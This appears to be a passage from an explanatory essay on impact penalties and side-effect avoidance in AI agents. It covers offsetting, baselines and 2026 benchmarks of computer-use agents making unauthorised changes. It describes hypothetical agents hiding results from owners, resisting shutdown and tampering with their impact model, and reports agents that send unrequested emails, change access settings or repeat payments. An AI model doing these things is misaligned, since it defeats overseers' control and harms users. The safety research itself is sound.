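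Other results from the same experiments are less encouraging. In a further set of runs on the easy levels, the agent kept 98% of the reward but caused just over half the unpenalised agent's side effects, instead of 28%. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the average reward from 30.9 to 12.1, and at 5 the agent stopped moving. With eight auxiliary goals the agent earned almost nothing, which surprised Turner and colleagues because more goals would be expected to protect more of the grid. Most of the runs tested agents on the levels they had trained on. When every attempt took place in a new level, the version that kept its reward intact reduced side effects by only about a fifth.

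An energy penalty would probably not achieve even a fifth here, since destroying a green cell takes one action, the same as destroying a red one.

### Ways round an impact measure

The choice of baseline also causes problems outside these tests. The agent that put the rescued vase back was offsetting, which means undoing its own effects to get closer to the baseline, much as an energy-penalised robot might switch off somebody's lamp. But some offsetting is desirable. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent loses points for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing also breaks the vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

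The inaction baseline does give the agent a reason to close the door, which is why the 2020 paper on future tasks recommends it. For the vase on the belt, the paper proposes changing the task reward so that the agent earns points for as long as the vase is whole, not just for lifting it off. This seems fair, since the purpose of the task was to keep the vase whole.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, doubt that this is enough. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. Many tasks, such as running a factory, have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off. They would prefer a baseline built from a causal diagram, which would protect the consequences of reaching the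 goal and let the agent undo its other effects. Someone would have to supply the diagram, and the paper leaves open how to extend the idea to tasks without a clear goal.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If the controller of a moving car does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent could then spill coffee in the car without a penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues add that forecasts in which the agent acts once and then stops don't suit actions that belong together. If the agent considers a jump, for example, the forecast leaves out the landing.

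A capable agent might also freeze parts of the world. The SafeLife agent that kept destroying yellow cells did this on a small scale. Under an inaction baseline, a much more powerful agent might hide its results from its owners so that they carry on as if it had done nothing, which would defeat the purpose of using it. If its movements disturb the weather, it might set up machines to control the weather so that its later actions cause no further deviation.

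Weather also brings back the problem of a penalty so large for every act that it no longer guides the agent's choice. Walking across a field can change where storms occur a few weeks later, so if the measure counts every change in the air, the penalty for steering a hurricane towards a city is hardly larger than the penalty for taking a walk. According to Lindner and colleagues, raising λ in such conditions produces an agent that does nothing, while lowering it produces one that can do serious harm. The problem grows as the agent gets better at predicting, because it traces more of the consequences of each step.

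Counting only the effects the agent foresees would reward it for not finding out who drinks from the river it pollutes. Lindner and colleagues preferred an earlier suggestion by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, to compare probabilities instead of particular futures, but knew of no working version. For example, the chance of a storm over the city next month is about the same whether or not the agent takes a walk, but much higher if the agent steers a storm there.

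The size of a change is also an imperfect guide to its harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and loses points for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. If λ is raised far enough, the agent shuts the plant, and no lower value makes it prefer the oxygen. *Low-impact agency*, a review by Naiff and Goel (2023), repeats a more extreme example of Armstrong's, in which an AI calculates that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. A penalty based on the mass moved would treat killing everyone as trivial by comparison. The designer therefore still has to specify which changes matter.

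Helpers are a problem for these penalties, as they were for energy. Attainable utility preservation measures changes in what the agent itself can achieve. If the agent builds a helper that it doesn't control, its own abilities may hardly change, however powerful the helper becomes. Naiff and Goel report that helpers don't evade measures that penalise only losses of ability, such as relative reachability. But those measures let the agent gain power, and a powerful agent can change a great deal and still be able to reverse those changes.

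Armstrong noticed another problem, which arises when two agents share a job and each would take over if the other stopped. If either agent took its null action, the outcome would barely change, so each appears to have no impact, no matter how much the two do together.

Finally, the agent calculates its impact from its own model of the world. Naiff and Goel argue that this gives it an incentive to alter the model until its plans look harmless, which resembles tampering with an energy meter. Protecting the model would be much harder than sealing a meter, because the agent also needs the model's forecasts for its work.

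### What defenders reply

Krakovna and colleagues described avoiding the failures in their grids as the bare minimum for an agent to be both safe and useful. They expected that other bad incentives might exist, and never claimed to have solved the problem.

Naiff and Goel give a stronger reason to continue, which is that impact may be easier to learn than human values. A measure that exaggerates the impact of harmless acts makes the agent less useful but not more dangerous, so the designer can err towards overestimating. The measure also needs to be accurate only for acts near the permitted limit. An agent that has to stay far below "invade a country" doesn't need an exact measure of how bad an invasion would be. And people who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a large event. This last point is convincing for invasions but weaker for the contents of somebody's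 desk, where people may disagree about whether moving a pile of papers is a significant change. Most of the side effects in these examples are more like moving the papers than invading a country.

A measure too crude to control an agent may still be useful as an alarm. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the agent should ask its designer before going on. The chemical plant would then report its waste products, and a person could check whether they were oxygen or poison. Energy use could also serve as an alarm, but it would miss an agent deleting a database, because that takes little energy.

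### Side effects of agents that use computers

Researchers can now study side effects in a more realistic setting, using language-model agents that send emails and edit files. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines collateral damage as any change an agent makes during an ordinary task that the user didn't authorise. For example, a user may ask an agent to deal with an email but not make clear which one. An agent that guesses and sends a reply may pass a test that checks only the final state, even though it couldn't have known which email the user meant.

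Collateral damage occurred in 15.2% of 2,211 runs with 11 leading models, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Success at the task was therefore a poor sign that an agent had left everything else alone. The rates varied widely between models and kinds of task. The benchmark includes traps for the agents, so these rates don't show how often damage happens in everyday use.

Other work has found similar behaviour. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a small, innocent change to the wording of a task caused a leading agent to alter a computer's remote-access settings for all users without permission. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a finding by Li that leading agents often repeat an action when they don't yet know whether the first attempt worked. They did so in 56–74% of cases where the first attempt was still in progress or the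 request had arrived twice. If the action is a payment, the user may pay twice. Giving each request a unique key, so that the receiving system could recognise a repeat, greatly reduced the problem without changing the agent's reward.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a verifier that checks, after an agent has acted, whether it did anything unrequested, such as adding extra items to a shopping basket. Besides working through a checklist, the verifier searches the record of the agent's actions separately for such acts. A serious one almost always makes the attempt count as a failure.

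In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents do one another favours, some of which, called trap favours, can harm a team that isn't there to object. A penalty on harmful favours reduced the share of trap favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. Telling agents about errors their earlier edits had caused, instead of penalising them, seemed to help them keep granting favours in safer ways. The penalty targeted a harm that the experimenters had already identified, so this result doesn't show that a general impact measure would work as well.

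*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) is closer to the general measures. It builds on attainable utility preservation, but the designer can replace the auxiliary goals with any scoring function, and the method adjusts λ while the agent works instead of fixing it beforehand. Its formal guarantee on how often violations occur addresses the difficulty of choosing a weight, but someone still has to decide what counts as a violation.

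The table compares energy with the main alternatives. The last row is the check that *Task Success Is Not Enough* uses to test agents, but a penalty could also be based on it.

| Measure | What the designer or agent must know | What it catches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy on the agent's own meter | the meter reading | very large physical plans | misses damage that takes little energy, and favours careless shortcuts |
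| Difference from the starting state | the state of the world then and now | any lasting change in still surroundings | the agent fights natural change or stops working |
| Relative reachability | which states the agent can reach, from now and from the baseline | irreversible losses, roughly by size | becomes unmanageable in large worlds, and treats precious and worthless things alike |
| Attainable utility preservation | how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals | lost options and gains in power | the agent can build a helper, and results depend on the goals chosen |
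| Future tasks | what people might want done later, and what would happen under the null action | damage that gets in the way of later work | the agent may undo its own results, and large worlds need rough estimates |
| Check for unauthorised changes | what the user has permitted in each task | unrequested emails, edits and purchases | someone has to set the limits for every task |
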